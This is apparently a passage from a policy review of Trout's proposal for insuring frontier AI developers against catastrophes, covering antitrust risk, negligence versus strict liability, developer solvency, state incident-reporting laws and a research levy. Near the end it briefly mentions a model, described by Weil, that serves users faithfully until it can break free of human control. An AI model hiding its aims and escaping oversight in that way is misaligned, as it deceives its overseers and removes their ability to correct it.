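Developers already face a lawsuit of this kind. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies over their leaders' public support for slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked about this for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but favoured official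 guidance.

The case could make developers' lawyers wary of any joint rule on when to release a model, although it doesn't involve insurance and is only a lawsuit, not a ruling. Joint grants for published research carry less risk, because they don't limit what anyone sells. Trout hopes that the government could encourage a mutual simply by endorsing it, but a law that defined the mutual's powers would protect its members better.

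### Would a monopoly insurer resist higher standards?

Trout worries that a monopoly insurer would resist higher standards under negligence law, but whether it would depends on how quickly its clients adopt a new safeguard. He still expects such an insurer to make sure every client meets the industry's usual standard.

Suppose accidents at the five developers cause $100 million of expected harm a year, and victims win a fifth of cases against a developer that follows the usual practice and every case against one that doesn't. Research then produces a safeguard that halves the chance of an accident, and using it becomes the usual practice.

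| | Expected harm per year | Insurer pays under negligence | Insurer pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | $100 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Three of the five adopt the safeguard | $70 million | $46 million | $70 million |
| All five adopt it | $50 million | $10 million | $50 million |

If two developers are slow to adopt the safeguard, the insurer's claims more than double under a negligence rule, even though harm falls by 30%. An insurer that can require all its clients to adopt the safeguard gains from the research instead. This may help explain why CRICO, which insured Harvard's teaching hospitals, asked the hospitals' anaesthetists to tackle the causes of accidents.

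Under strict liability, the insurer could still justify spending five times as much on the research as under negligence, because it saves $50 million a year rather than $10 million once everyone adopts the safeguard. Trout favours strict liability for the catastrophes that his narrow mandate would cover.

### Could developers pay for their own accidents?

In his December 2025 paper, Trout asked whether each developer could survive a sudden $20 billion bill, his estimate of the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. He thought the bill might bankrupt most of the start-ups, although OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise more money. For Anthropic, he relied on a March 2025 report that valued the company at about $60 billion.

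That estimate is out of date for Anthropic. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company had sold about $81 billion of shares and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. A $20 billion bill would be just over 1% of that value. A serious accident would also push down the share price, but a bill of this size now seems unlikely to bankrupt the company.

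The flotation weakens the case for insurance as a way to make sure anyone Anthropic harms gets paid. It supports Trout's view that the race for market share is a bigger problem than bankruptcy. It also makes Anthropic better able to insure itself through a captive, so his proposed ban on captives matters more.

No developer is rich enough to cover the losses from the worst disasters. Trout cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly nine times Anthropic's value after that first day.

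### Harm beyond the insurer's own collapse

The threat of insolvency makes an insurer more careful, especially because regulators step in as its capital runs low. But the insurer loses nothing more once damage exceeds the policy limit or its ability to pay. Trout thinks this problem is small if the limit is high, since developers and insurers probably can't do much more for safety once the damage reaches a certain size. That may be true of precautions such as testing, but it is less convincing for research, where another $100 million can always pay for more work.

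The table shows who would gain from research that lowers the chance of a disaster by a tenth. The disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and, without the research, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The developer in the second row has no insurance, and the one in the third row does one large training run a year.

| Who pays | Expected cost per year | Saving from the research per year |
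|---|---|---|
| Insurer with a $2 billion limit | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Strictly liable developer worth $500 billion | $50 million | $5 million |
| Developer under the AI Disaster Insurance Program | $100 million | $10 million |

The public would gain $10 million a year. Only the government's fee gives anyone an equally large reason to fund the research, because it charges for the whole harm in advance. For the same reason, the fee could account for human extinction, after which nobody could bring or pay a claim. The government would have to put a value on extinction, and that value would depend heavily on the survey.

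Trout accepts that no private insurer can cover extinction, but hopes that preventing smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. This is plausible for work on monitoring AI agents, which could stop both small and large attacks. It is less plausible for the kind of model Weil describes, which serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to break free of human control. Such a model might cause no claims before the disaster, so its insurer would have no losses to learn from and would not expect prevention to save it money.

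### What state reporting laws would give an insurer

Three states have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose information an insurer would need. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, and a similar law will take effect in Illinois. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

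An insurer could use the published frameworks to compare what developers have promised, and an auditor's findings to check whether they kept those promises. Incident reports would be even more useful for research because they can include failures that nearly caused a loss, which insurance claims would miss. With enough reports, researchers could see which safeguards fail most often and work on those first.

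The reports go to the government, so an insurer might have to require its clients to send it copies. A report written within 72 hours may also be too early to identify the cause. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, far less than a developer might lose in court if a report helped to prove it negligent. An insurer could add a stronger penalty by refusing to pay for any accident its client concealed.

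### A research levy without an insurer

The AI Disaster Insurance Program would still fund research if the government dropped the insurance and kept the fee, which Trout compares to a tax on harm. A simpler levy could charge every frontier developer the same small share of its revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026). A levy of 0.1% would raise about $50 million a year from OpenAI alone.

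The mutual would probably spend much less. If it devoted 1.1% of its premiums to research, as New Zealand's disaster insurer does, five developers paying a combined $600 million to $1 billion a year would provide about $7 million to $11 million. A legislature could set either percentage higher. Because the levy would not depend on whether research saved an insurer money, it could pay for speculative new ways of building AI or for research on extinction risk. Trout agrees that public grants remain essential for research that developers neglect.

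A levy also avoids several of the mutual's problems, because nobody has to price a catastrophe, inspect a competitor's model or obtain protection from antitrust law. But a legislature could divert the money or leave it unspent, as Congress has done with most of the oil spill fund. Officials would have to choose good projects without an insurer's financial stake in the results. A flat levy also would not make developers use the safeguards the research produced, whereas an insurer could require them as a condition of cover.
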